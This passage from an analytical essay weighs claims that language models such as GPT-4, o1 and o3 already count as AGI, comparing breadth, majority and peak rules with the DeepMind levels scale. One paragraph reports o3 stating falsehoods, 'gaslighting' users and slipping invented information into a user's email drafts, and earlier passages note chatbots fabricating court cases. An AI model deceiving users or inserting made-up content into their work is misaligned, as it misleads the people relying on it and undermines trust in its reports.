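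This objection confuses how a system works with what it can do. A person also uses one brain to summarize a report and to calm an angry customer, and may be good at only one of the two. If a model can score well on one task and poorly on the other, it makes sense to count them separately. But Bender is right that the list consists of vague labels with no test attached, so it can't show that a model does any of the tasks well. The claim that models can handle any kind of sensory input or movement is weaker still, because it is qualified with "in principle." Bender calls this a citation to the future.

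The fifth premise, that AGI doesn't have to be flawless, is correct because people aren't flawless either, but it doesn't excuse every flaw. A system with only the flaws of ordinary people would be at human level without being superintelligent, so a critic can demand only that a system have no other flaws. Some of the flaws that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admit are ones people share, such as biases and slips in arithmetic. Others are not, such as citing court cases that never happened, which a competent lawyer does not do.

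### The comparison with ENIAC

The essay compares the chatbots of 2023 with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. Unlike earlier machines such as the Differential Analyzer, ENIAC could carry out instructions in sequence, repeat them, and choose between them depending on a result. Later computers far exceed its speed, memory and reliability, but it has a place in history as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expect people to look back on ChatGPT and its contemporaries in the same way, as the first real examples of AGI, though poor ones. Hanna doubts that ENIAC's place in history is as settled as they suggest.

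The comparison shows that a machine can be the first of its kind and still be bad at its job, but it is less helpful on what makes a machine general. In their April 2025 essay *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence*, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika describe ENIAC as the first real-life universal Turing machine, a device that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. For computers, "general" therefore has an exact meaning that doesn't depend on speed, and a slow computer still gets the right answer. The models of 2023 had no comparable guarantee. A chatbot that invents a court case has failed at the task, even if it is an early model.

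ENIAC was also general but not intelligent, and nobody calls it AGI. The step from a general machine to a generally intelligent one depends on the argument's fourth premise, that the models do this wide range of work competently.

### A low level in nearly every domain

"Pretty much any information task" is a very high quota. The level is harder to find because the essay gives no pass mark or test scores, but the flaws it excuses suggest that the level is low. If a model can make simple arithmetic mistakes and invent sources and still be AGI, then "competently" must mean something like "passably", which makes the essay's rule a breadth rule.

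Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, read the essay similarly. On their scale, an "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, while a "Competent" one is at least as good as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. They place the essay's definition of AGI at the "Emerging" level, along with ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2. They agree that generality is crucial but think a system must also perform well, and a model that can write code or do mathematics but is not reliably correct does not yet perform well enough. They rated the chatbots "Competent" at some tasks, such as short essays and simple programs, and only "Emerging" at most others, including mathematics and factual accuracy.

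The scores that Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4 allow a rough check of this claim. The check leaves out sight and hearing, because the essay considers only tasks that people can pose and answer in words, and long-term memory storage, because no single conversation can test it. GPT-4 scores at least 20 out of 100 in six of the seven remaining domains, at least 30 in five, and at least 50 in only two. A breadth rule that allows one exception therefore makes GPT-4 AGI only if the passing score is about 20.

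GPT-4's zero, however, is in on-the-spot reasoning, the domain closest to the new tasks on which the essay's argument depends. The tests in that domain may be harder than the essay's argument requires, and coarse scoring can miss a little ability. Still, these scores don't support the idea that GPT-4 was competent at new problems in general.

### A scorecard and a yes-or-no title

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig write that general intelligence calls for a "multidimensional scorecard" instead of a single yes-or-no verdict, but their title, "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here", is such a verdict. They could reply that whether a system is general is a yes-or-no question, since they see a "meaningful discontinuity" between narrow and general systems, and that the scorecard shows how good the system is.

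But the essay also argues that general intelligence is continuous, citing a study of arithmetic tests. When the test uses only five-digit numbers, small models get everything wrong and models above a certain size get most problems right, which looks like a sudden jump. If the test also includes shorter numbers and gives partial credit for correct digits, the models improve gradually. General intelligence may likewise appear to arrive suddenly because of how people score the tests. If it is continuous, calling a system AGI would require a cut-off, which the essay doesn't give.

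The scale by Morris and colleagues had a similar problem. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized it in 2025 for treating generality as a choice between "narrow" and "general", and proposed five degrees based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are. Researchers have also begun to build the scorecards the essay asked for, including the ten-domain profile and the framework based on cognitive abilities in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026).

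### Marcus and Davis on competence

Marcus wrote his rebuttal with Ernie Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. They attack the fourth premise most directly. According to Marcus and Davis, language models could not count, multiply five-digit numbers, reason reliably about family relationships or stick to the rules of chess, although the training data presumably explained all of these. Marcus adds that his nine-year-old was better than the models at the multiplication. The models also made things up when they wrote biographies.

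A claim about "pretty much any" task allows for exceptions, so a few counterexamples can't refute it. But Marcus and Davis also list answering questions, summarizing, writing factual prose and reading a whole book, which are a large part of what people do with language. The essay's own examples of invented citations and arithmetic mistakes support their objection. If "competently" means what an employer would mean by it, the fourth premise was false in 2023. A lower standard of competence could make the premise true, but it would also make the claim that AGI has arrived much less impressive.

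Both sides have doubts about exam results as evidence. Marcus and Davis suspect that the essay is really about good benchmark results, and object that nobody outside OpenAI knows how many law exams were in GPT-4's training data. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves warn that developers often tune models narrowly to the kinds of question on a test, and say that models that pass the exams for lawyers and doctors are not fully qualified to be either. The fourth premise therefore has little evidence in its favor.

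Marcus and Davis also object to the statement that current models have achieved "the most important parts" of AGI. They argue that nobody can know which parts are most important until somebody has built the whole thing. They suspect that planning and keeping an accurate picture of the world over time may turn out to be essential, and models were weak at both. This is a good objection to a claim about progress toward AGI, but it doesn't apply to a definition of AGI as generality. The essay switches between the claim and the definition.

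### Does reliability belong to the concept?

Marcus defined AGI in 2022 as a flexible, general intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, he says that Goertzel and Legg approved this wording and that Voss did not object. This is strong evidence against the claim that critics added reliability to the definition only after the chatbots appeared, but three people's agreement doesn't establish what the rest of the field meant by the term.

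Marcus uses the example of a calculator to explain why reliability matters. People are bad at multiplying long numbers, but nobody would buy a calculator that was only better than the average person, because a calculator should be right every time. He thinks AGI should not fail at such arithmetic either.

The example sets a higher standard than his definition. A system "comparable to human intelligence" could make mistakes about as often as a person, whereas a calculator has to be nearly perfect. We expect that of a calculator because it is a tool with one job. The same expectation doesn't obviously apply to something that is supposed to resemble a mind, since a person who gets long multiplications wrong is still intelligent.

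Marcus makes a better point in the same post, that an AGI should do what people ask, decline what it can't do, and know the difference. A person who is bad at mental arithmetic usually knows it and reaches for a pencil. The chatbots of 2023 often gave wrong answers as confidently as right ones, so their users couldn't tell when to check. Morris and colleagues also treat knowing when to ask for help as necessary for generality. On this view, knowing one's limits is itself an ability, and a breadth rule can include it as one more domain.

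### Graphics chips, the web and specialized tools

Marcus and Davis accept that models trained to predict the next word turned out to be useful for many other things. They reply that this is common in the history of technology and doesn't make a technology AGI. Engineers developed graphics chips for video games, and people later used them to train AI systems and mine cryptocurrency. The World Wide Web began as a way to share scientific papers and became a place to shop.

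The comparison with a graphics chip is a good objection to the view that being useful for unplanned purposes is enough, but the essay's argument requires more. A graphics chip does something new only after a programmer has written software for it, whereas a user can describe a new task to a language model in a sentence and get an attempt at it. The comparison therefore doesn't count against the third premise. It does show that versatility and intelligence are different, so the argument still depends on how well the models perform.

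Marcus and Davis also make a weaker argument, that if language models were AGI, presumably everybody would use them for everything. They note that the best systems of the time in robotics, planning, game playing and many scientific applications made little or no use of transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. But people are generally intelligent and still use calculators and chess programs, because a specialized tool is often cheaper or better. Specialized tools could also be cheaper or better than an AGI, especially one no better than an average person.

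### Whether the essay lowered the bar

Marcus and Davis accuse the essay of moving the goalposts. They asked Legg, who had helped to name AGI and worked at the same company as Agüera y Arcas, whether he accepted the argument. By their account, he answered diplomatically but confirmed that it had lowered the bar. They also describe Melanie Mitchell as diplomatic, but at least as annoyed as they were by the essay's condescending tone. Much of the essay attributes the reluctance to acknowledge AGI to motives such as a wish to keep humans special or worries about the economy. Some critics may have had such motives, but the systems still made errors in multiplication.

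Legg's own standard was that a system should do better than a typical person on virtually all the cognitive tasks people can typically do. This requires about as much breadth as the essay does, but a higher level of performance. That autumn Marcus also criticized Legg, comparing his standard to lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven. All three positions require breadth but differ on the level of performance, which is lowest in the essay, higher for Legg and highest for Marcus.

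The accusation is partly fair, because Legg's standard and the 2022 definition both require more than passable work. The essay does keep the term's original contrast between general and narrow systems, but it drops the human-level performance that many people had also come to expect.

### Which of the failures still hold in 2026

GPT-5's 2025 scores help answer this, as does what people on both sides have conceded since. Models have improved further in 2026, so the failures GPT-5 had overcome are unlikely to have returned, and those it still showed may be gone.

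| Failure cited in 2023 | Later evidence | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Five-digit multiplication | GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics, from arithmetic to calculus | No |
| Reading a full-length book | GPT-5 got full marks in reading and writing, and the best models can now take in about as much text as *The Lord of the Rings* | Largely no |
| Chess rules and family relationships | On-the-spot reasoning rose from 0 to 70 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which is only indirect evidence | Unclear, probably much reduced |
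| Writing facts without inventing any | Agüera y Arcas conceded in 2025 that models still make surprising errors | In part |
| Driving a car | Related models that developers train for the purpose can drive, but that is not a skill of chatbots in general | Yes, for a chatbot |

The multiplication example was the most memorable one in 2023, but it is now the least useful to a critic. In 2026 Marcus instead opened a post with a new example of a ridiculous mistake and repeated his objection that benchmarks don't capture flexibility in the real world. That objection is harder to refute with a new model, but it is also harder to test unless the critic says which real-world tasks would count.

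In an interview with MIT's Poggio Lab in early 2026, Agüera y Arcas complained that people still cite errors as if models made them every time, when models that failed every time a year earlier now fail 1% of the time. He gave no data for these figures. Even if they are right, they don't settle whether the models are reliable enough, because a 1% error rate would easily satisfy a breadth rule that requires only a low level of performance but would be unacceptable in a calculator.

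None of this makes the 2023 claim true in retrospect, because Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were writing about the models of that time, which had most of these failings.

### Sloan's plain reading

The novelist and programmer Robin Sloan made a simpler form of the argument in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)* (January 2026). Sloan argues that earlier landmark systems such as AlphaGo did only one thing, sometimes spectacularly, whereas language models do many. The key word in "artificial general intelligence" is "general", so on Sloan's plain reading, language models are AGI. Sloan dates AGI's arrival to 2020, when OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT. By Sloan's account, the paper showed that GPT-3 outperformed specially trained models on a wide range of language tasks.

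That is a lower level than the one in the 2023 essay, and the comparison is with other machines. A system could beat every specialized program of 2020 and still be far worse than a person. Sloan admits that current models have severe limits. They have no access to most of the physical world, and they struggle with new puzzles that people solve in minutes. Sloan calls what they have "immediate" generality, as opposed to the "eventual" generality of a diligent human who keeps working. The distinction is useful, but many people would expect AGI to have eventual generality, which the models lack.

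Sloan does add a premise through a thought experiment. Suppose someone had visited the team behind the GPT-3 paper in 2020 with a laptop connected to the models of 2026. Sloan has no doubt that the team would have called what they saw AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika made the same argument in 2025 about a researcher from 2002. They argue that if earlier experts would have applied the word, people who refuse to apply it now must have changed its meaning.

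The thought experiment about a researcher from 2002 is a reasonable way to find out what a word used to mean, but its result is imaginary, and first impressions of a chatbot are a poor guide. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig warned in 2023 that people tend to mistake fluent language for intelligence. The researcher might well say "AGI" on the first day and take it back after a month of checking the output. Legg, one of the people who chose the term around 2002, had used modern chatbots when he declined to endorse the claim in 2023. Those models were weaker than the ones in the thought experiment, so his answer doesn't refute it, but it shows that a researcher of that generation could be impressed by chatbots and still not endorse the claim that they are AGI.

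Sloan also proposes a rule of thumb, "Robin's Razor", that anyone who is busy distinguishing kinds of generality is already looking at AGI. Taken literally, the rule would wrongly count a graphics chip as AGI, because Marcus and Davis distinguished the chip's generality from that of a mind.

The rest of Sloan's case is openly strategic, giving a reason to say that AGI has arrived but no evidence that it has. Sloan argues that AI companies benefit from a goal that keeps receding, because they can always ask for a bit more money and electricity to reach it. If the public declares that they have already succeeded, the companies have to explain what the achievement is good for.

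### What Agüera y Arcas added later

Agüera y Arcas has repeated the claim several times since 2023 and has moved the arrival date earlier. In *What is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas (2025) writes that a next-word predictor seemingly became "a real AI" in 2021, referring to LaMDA, a Google chatbot. In the Poggio Lab interview, he said LaMDA was really dumb compared with any current model but could already write a short working program, analyze a short poem and explain a joke, all in a minimal form. His rule is still based on breadth, but the level of skill it requires is now close to the lowest at which a system can do a task at all.

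The essay with Manyika adds the premise that individual humans are now less general than AI models, because no single person has comparable breadth. The authors admit that a human expert can still beat the models in nearly any given domain. They illustrate the difference in breadth with Humanity's Last Exam, a test by nearly 1,000 experts in more than 100 fields, with questions on subjects such as Roman tombstones and hummingbird tendons. The best models of early 2025 scored between 3.3% and 18.8%, and the authors suspect that the median person would score close to zero.

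This claim goes beyond the 2023 essay, which never said how broad a person is. It holds if breadth means the number of subjects on which someone can say something useful. It is much less clear if breadth also includes remembering what happened last month, getting better at a job over a year or finding the way around a building. People do these things without effort, and a list of academic subjects leaves them out.

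A second addition is hard to reconcile with the original essay. In Hindustan Times' *Google’s Blaise Aguera y Arcas*, he says that models became general the moment developers began to train them without a specific task in mind, because this "got rid of the narrow". This is plausible if he means to explain how models became general, but if he means it as a criterion, it makes AGI depend on how people train a system. In 2023 he and Norvig rejected such criteria when critics proposed them, arguing that a system should only have to pass the test.

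His most useful addition, made in the Poggio Lab interview, is that machines and people should both be judged on many problems of the same type. He notes that some people get any given brain teaser wrong, and nobody concludes from this that people can't reason. He accepts that models are jagged, meaning strong at some tasks and weak at others, but says that people are jagged too, with different strengths and weaknesses.

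Counting failures this way is enough to dismiss a single silly answer posted by a critic, but not a weakness that shows up every time. Agüera y Arcas describes one such weakness himself. He says that models can hold an enormous text in view, but that this has not turned into long-term memory. They get worse as a conversation fills up, because they fail to keep track of which instructions have changed. Agents get around the problem by keeping notes in files. He still considers such systems generally intelligent, so for him even a lasting gap in memory doesn't outweigh breadth.

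## The claims that o1 and o3 were AGI because they beat most people

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig asked only that a system do nearly everything passably. Two later claims, both about OpenAI's "reasoning models", set the higher standard of doing better than people. OpenAI (2024) trained the first of these models, o1, with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem in written steps before answering. Its successor, o3, could also search the web and run code partway through a task.

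### Kazemi on o1

In early December 2024, days after the full release of o1, Vahid Kazemi, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, posted on X that the company had already achieved AGI and that o1 made this "even more clear". He conceded that its models were not yet "better than any human at any task" but wrote that they were "better than most humans at most tasks".

This is a majority rule, and Kazemi is unusual among people making such claims in stating his rule. He cites no particular success, and he compares o1 with people in general. Under his rule, o1 can fail at a minority of tasks and still qualify, and a task doesn't count as a failure if only a minority of people do better at it. He doesn't say what result would change his mind, but his rule implies that he would be wrong if most people beat o1 at more than half the tasks on a fair list. The words "even more clear" imply that some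 earlier model had already passed, though he doesn't say which.

Going from "any human at any task" to "most humans at most tasks", as Kazemi does, lowers both the skill required and the share of tasks an AI must do that well. It skips the standards in between, such as beating a typical person at virtually every task, which is roughly what Legg asked for. Agreeing that AGI needn't be superhuman at everything is therefore not a reason to accept "most tasks".

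The phrase is also ambiguous. Suppose that a model competes with three people at three tasks, and the table shows who wins.

| | Translation | Arithmetic | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | model | model | Ana |
| Ben | model | Ben | Ben |
| Carla | Carla | model | Carla |

The model beats two of the three people at translation and two of the three at arithmetic, so it beats most people at most tasks. But Ben beats it at arithmetic and cooking, and Carla beats it at translation and cooking, so most people beat the model at most tasks. Both statements are true because Ben and Carla are good at different things. Test results usually come task by task, which suits the first statement, but someone asking whether a machine matches a typical person may have the second in mind.

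The rest of Kazemi's post responds to people who say that language models only follow recipes. He argues that the scientific method is also a recipe (observe, hypothesize, verify) and that anything can be learned from examples. Even if he is right, his argument is about what some network could eventually learn, and it isn't evidence of what o1 could do that December.

In *Have We Achieved General AI* (2024), a blogger at Neurologica called the claim "somewhat reasonable" under Kazemi's definition of AGI but still rejected it. The blogger argued that language models only recombine human work, as in art, and so can't be better than the people they depend on. This doesn't follow, since a student who learned everything from a teacher can overtake the teacher. The blogger also objected that models are brittle and easy to throw off, which is a better argument because a model that beats most people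 on the usual version of a task may lose to them on a slightly altered one. The blogger described current models as multi-purpose narrow AI and said people could either keep the word AGI for systems that derive new knowledge from a general understanding of the world, or let it cover current language models and find a new term for human-level thinking.

### What it takes to beat most people

Al-Sibai objected that Kazemi was rewarding sheer variety, "even if the end result is dubious". Kazemi's phrase "better than most humans" does set a standard of quality, but that standard is very low for many tasks, so the objection still has some force.

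Suppose a share s of adults can do a task and the rest can't do it at all. A system that beats everyone who can't do it, and a fraction p of those who can, beats 1 − s + sp of all adults. If 5% of adults can do the task and the system is worse than all of them (s = 0.05, p = 0), it still beats 95% of adults. If fewer than half of adults can do a task, a system can beat most people at it without beating anyone who can do it. For example, a system that writes a dubious legal brief may well have written a better one than most people could.

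Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scale closes this gap. For every level above "Emerging", Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, they would compare its English writing with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

| Level | Performance required | Examples of narrow systems | Examples of general systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | people doing small tasks through an online platform |
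| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | none |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

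A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. The chatbots of 2023 were "Competent" at only some tasks, so they were rated "Emerging" despite their breadth. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarizes the scale and places systems from around 2024, the year of o1, no higher than "Emerging".

Kazemi's claim is compatible with this rating. Most people are unskilled at most skilled tasks, so a system that is somewhat better than an unskilled person at such a task is also better than most people. For skilled work, Kazemi therefore claimed little more for o1 than the DeepMind team had claimed for ChatGPT a year earlier, and the remaining dispute is whether "Emerging AGI" is AGI. His claim is stronger for things nearly every adult can do, such as remembering what a colleague said last week. Most people are skilled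 at those tasks, and it is much less obvious that o1 beat them.

The team is less clear about its quota than about its percentiles, which have stayed the same since 2023. The scale's wording is "most" tasks, which sounds like a majority rule. Later in the paper, the team writes that the required share will probably be very high but short of 100%, because individual people are uneven too. It also writes that finding tasks people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at some level. Read strictly, that would allow hardly any exceptions. A follow-up, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), describes the AGI level as the floor of a system's abilities, with spikes rising above it, so the quota has moved from "most" toward "all".

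### Cowen on o3

On 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released o3, Tyler Cowen wrote on Marginal Revolution that he thought it was AGI, "seriously". He told readers to ask it lots of questions and then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He also wrote "I know it when I see it", borrowing a US Supreme Court justice's remark about obscenity. He added that AGI would not be much of a social event, since people would need a long time to learn to use it, and he expected no large moves in securities prices.

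This first post gives an impression but no rule. Its only threshold is what a person expected AGI to be like, which differs between readers. Someone raised on science fiction could ask o3 the same questions and be disappointed.

In his second post, the next day, he wrote that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" on "a vast array of topics and methods". Besides the question about Burliuk's prices, he gave two more that he thought even experts would struggle to answer as well as o3: why Roberto Bolaño's prose is so electrifying, and how Donald Trump's trade policy would affect Knoxville, Tennessee.

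The second post comes much closer to a rule. A breadth rule needs only modest competence, so "wipes the floor" is too strong for it. He also admits that quite simple questions can trick o3, which excludes a weakest-domain rule. That leaves a majority rule with a high required level, or a peak rule that rewards expert-level answers to a few hard questions.

### The calculator and the chess engine

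A rule that judged systems only by their best skill would make the pocket calculator AGI, because it beats everyone at long division. The DeepMind team doesn't count calculators as AI at all. Stockfish, a free chess program, would also qualify, since it plays better than any human, though it can do nothing else. Under this rule, AGI would have arrived no later than 1997, with Deep Blue. The people who chose the term "AGI" a few years later did so to exclude such machines.

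Requiring superhuman performance in several domains instead of one doesn't help much. A programmer could put a calculator, Stockfish and the protein-folding program AlphaFold behind one menu, and the result would be superhuman in three domains but unable to read a letter.

Someone who wants to keep a peak rule can count only certain peaks, such as running a company or doing original research. But these tasks are impressive partly because they require many abilities at once, including planning, writing, judging people and noticing one's own mistakes. A system that excelled at them would already be broad, so the restricted rule implicitly requires breadth.

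Morris and colleagues think that very uneven systems with strong abilities in certain sectors could transform society long before any system performs well at every skill. Peaks in ability are therefore worth watching for, but this doesn't make them a criterion for AGI.

Cowen presumably doesn't think that Stockfish is AGI either. The phrase "pretty much across the board" in his second post separates o3 from Stockfish, so the best reconstruction of his rule is a majority rule that compares the system with human experts. But he wrote that post a day after giving his verdict, and may have been defending an impression instead of describing how he reached it.

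### Marcus on the missing argument

Marcus replied within a day or so in *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy*. The reply contains a good deal of abuse, but it also makes two objections to Cowen's reasoning. First, Cowen engages with none of the existing definitions of AGI, whether from Legg, Goertzel and Voss or from Marcus himself. Marcus describes the classic definition as, roughly, a system that can do anything cognitive that a human can. Second, Cowen offers no argument for why o3 counts as AGI when earlier models did not.

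The second objection is stronger. Someone who announces that a threshold was crossed on a particular day ought to be able to say what was different the day before, even if AGI is, as Cowen could say, one of the many things people recognize but can't define. Cowen compares o3 with people and never with o1 or GPT-4. In December 2024, a preview of o3 had already done so well on one benchmark that some people wondered whether it was AGI. The benchmark's creator, François Chollet, said it was not, Fortune (2024) reported.

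The "I know it when I see it" test also works only if different people reach the same conclusion. Ethan Mollick read Cowen's post, tried the same model that week, and found it extremely impressive, but wrote that he didn't know whether it was AGI.

### Addition and invented facts

Marcus also cited a test by Colin Fraser, a persistent skeptic, in which o3 added large integers correctly about 87% of the time. Marcus thought this far worse than the 100% that many programs would score.

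A majority rule compares a system with people, not with other programs, and Marcus gives no human score for the same sums. Most people would probably score below 87% in their heads and above it with a pencil, so the result depends on which aids each side may use. Fraser's finding is strong evidence against expecting a computer to be as reliable as a calculator. It does little to weaken the claim that o3 beats most people at most tasks, even if o3 loses at addition.

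The weakness outlasted o3, at least for a while. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits, asking for just the answer. As the numbers grew, accuracy dropped well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. That version usually wrote a short program to do the sum, and it still made mistakes when it didn't use the program or copied the result wrongly. The other models mostly failed by shifting one of the numbers by a few places or mishandling a carry when a column added up to 9 or 10. These two errors account for 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes and 63% of GPT-5's. The tested models all date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers point out that mathematicians were already using such systems to solve open problems by then.

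The carrying errors behaved much like independent events. If a model makes such an error on each borderline column with probability p, its chance of avoiding them all in a sum with n such columns is (1 − p)ⁿ. The same applies to a job made up of many sums. If o3 got each sum right 87% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get ten in a row right only about 25% of the time. Under a majority rule that treats addition and bookkeeping as separate tasks, it could then pass addition and clearly fail bookkeeping, even though bookkeeping consists largely of addition.

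Marcus's other evidence came from Transluce, a company that studies how language models reason. It posted a long series of examples of o3 making false statements and, as Marcus describes it, gaslighting its users. People who liked the model noticed this too. In *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits o3 with remarkably complex work from a single prompt but complains that it "just says things", many of them untrue. He quotes Peter Wildeford, who found o3 smarter than any other model he had used but caught it trying to slip invented information into his email drafts.

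Fabrication is a more serious problem for a majority rule than bad addition, and it is harder to score. A model that invents facts can do so in a report, a legal brief or a medical summary, which would justify a lower mark for each. If fabrication counted as a single failed task, called factual accuracy, o3 would lose only one point among many. Cowen's three questions are also a poor test for fabrication, because none has an answer key and a fluent but invented explanation of Burliuk's prices would impress most readers as much as a true one.

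### Mollick's "Jagged AGI"

Mollick's *On Jagged AGI* (2025), the post that introduced the phrase, describes a success and a failure. For the success, he gave o3 a single prompt asking it to invent slogans for a mail-order cheese shop, choose the best, draw up financial and marketing plans, design a logo and build a mock website. o3 did all of this, including web research, in less than two minutes.

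o3 failed on a riddle in which a boy arrives at an emergency room after a car accident and the surgeon says, "I can operate on this boy!" The riddle then asks how this is possible. Nothing in the story needs explaining, but o3 answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. That is the answer to a well-known older riddle, in which the surgeon *can't* operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. Mollick thinks that o3 had seen the old version so often that it didn't adapt to the new one. Some readers of his site, One Useful Thing, said they had assumed a typo and made the same mistake. So even this favorite example doesn't clearly show o3 doing worse than most people, although a careful person would get it right on a second reading.

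Mollick applied the phrase to both o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and his description contains two conditions. The first is that the system is superhuman in enough areas to change how people live and work. This is a peak rule, and the number of areas it requires depends on their effects. The second is that the system can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some that nobody specifically trained it for. Mollick needs the second condition because, as he says, calculators are also superhuman at some things and unreliable at others. The combined rule therefore requires modest breadth as well as superhuman ability in some areas.

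The phrase "jagged AGI" could mean a kind of AGI, as a racing car is a kind of car, or something short of AGI, as a toy car is not a real car. Marcus took it to mean something short of AGI and reported that Mollick had acknowledged that o3 "was not really AGI, or was at best 'jagged' AGI". Only the second half of this matches what Mollick wrote. When a reader told him it was a plain fact that current AI fell short of OpenAI's definition, Mollick replied that this was obviously up for debate. He also thought that definition was a very high bar compared with others.

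Morris and colleagues separate the two things that Mollick's phrase combines. For each task they take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which shows how far the model is above or below people:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Each z-score is capped at 3 in either direction so that one extreme score can't outweigh the rest. The standard deviation of a model's z-scores is its jaggedness index, which is zero for a model that is equally far above or below people at everything. In the worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a z-score of 1.99 on a mathematics contest and -1.02 on a set of visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro is above the human average on both, with z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, and its index is lower, at 0.91. Two tasks are far too few to judge either model, and the human averages come from different groups, since the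 people who sit the contest are strong mathematics students. But the example shows how one could check a claim that a model beats most people at a given task, which neither Kazemi nor Cowen tried to do.

### Which tasks count toward "most"

Even with scores against people for every task, a majority rule would be incomplete, because "most tasks" has no meaning until somebody lists the tasks. Suppose a system passes 6 tasks out of 10. If each of the four failed tasks is split into two, the system passes 6 out of 14, or 43%, and loses its majority without having changed. Splitting the tasks it passes would raise its share instead. Household chores can count as one task, or as cooking, laundry, ironing and a dozen more. Cowen's three questions can count as three tasks, because they concern literature, the art market and regional trade, or as one, because each requires a short, well-informed explanation.

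Morris and colleagues describe three ways to draw up the list, each with drawbacks:

- Cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning give a manageable list of about 10 to 20 categories. But it is uncertain whether a machine that does well on tests of them will also do well at practical work, and a human list may leave out abilities that people lack.
- Practical skills are easier for users to interpret. But a US government database has 232 work activities and a European one has about 14,000 skills, and any shorter selection is partly arbitrary.
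- The tasks for which people actually use AI matter most to policymakers. But this list changes constantly and follows developments instead of anticipating them. It would also flatter the models, since people tend to stop giving a model work that it does badly.

In July 2026 two machine-learning researchers, Andrew Gordon Wilson and Yann LeCun, disagreed over which tasks to count. Wilson counted problems that can be solved on paper, and LeCun responded with driving and household robots. A language model can do very well on Wilson's list, but it does much worse on a list of what people do in a day, because so much of the day involves moving things and getting around.

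Counting tasks can't settle this disagreement, because problems on paper will always be more numerous simply because they are easy to produce. Weighting tasks by the hours people spend on them would favor LeCun, while weighting them by the schooling they require would favor Wilson. Readers of Cowen's second post had already had the same argument. New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025) records one of them warning that reasoning is easy for machines and that sensing and moving are hard. Another replied that a body is a separate problem from doing knowledge work with digital tools. The second reader's view matches the DeepMind scale, on which physical skills make a system more general but aren't required for AGI.

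LeCun goes further than his examples suggest and argues that people aren't general either. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that evolution made us good at the tasks our survival depended on, and that we overlook other tasks because we can't do them. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, who is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't particularly hard to write a program that beats him. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have replied that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun and his co-authors answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

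If the list contained every computable task, people would fail a majority rule. Anyone who uses such a rule has to restrict the list to things that people do or care about, and that restriction determines much of the verdict. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly object that the phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter would require evaluators to test a system against a set of tasks that never stops growing. They prefer to measure how quickly a system learns new tasks. This is sensible, but someone still has to choose the new tasks, and a system that learns board games in minutes may need years to learn plumbing.

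The practical remedy is to fix the list of tasks or domains before testing. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* counts broad domains instead of single tasks, which makes it harder to gain a majority by splitting categories. On its scale, operating successfully across the majority of human cognitive domains is only the fourth of five degrees of generality. Some splitting can also leave the result unchanged when a system passes comfortably. At a passing score of 30, GPT-5 passes a majority of both the ten domains used by Hendrycks and colleagues and their 47 narrower abilities.

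*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, the later Google DeepMind proposal, specifies both the abilities to test and the people to compare a system with. It lists ten mental faculties, including perception, attention, learning and social cognition, and would give the same tests, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system's score in each faculty would be the percentage of these adults it outperforms. This would make Kazemi's claim testable, since a model that outperformed more than half of the sample in each of six faculties would be better than most of these people at most of the listed abilities. Under the proposal, the same model would still have significant cognitive weaknesses if it fell below the median in any of the other four.

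## Glaring weaknesses as grounds for refusing the label

People who deny that a system is AGI usually point to something it gets wrong, such as o3's sums or the playlists that GPT-5.6 moved only under supervision. It takes an argument to get from such a failure to a verdict, and critics rarely write it out. A reconstruction needs two premises:

1. A general intelligence can do what ordinary people find easy.
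2. This system fails at something that ordinary people find easy.
3. Therefore it is not a general intelligence, however strong its peaks.

If the first premise covers everything that people find easy, one failure is enough for the conclusion to follow, and the critic is using a weakest-domain rule. If it covers nearly everything, one failure isn't enough, and the critic has to show that there are too many failures.

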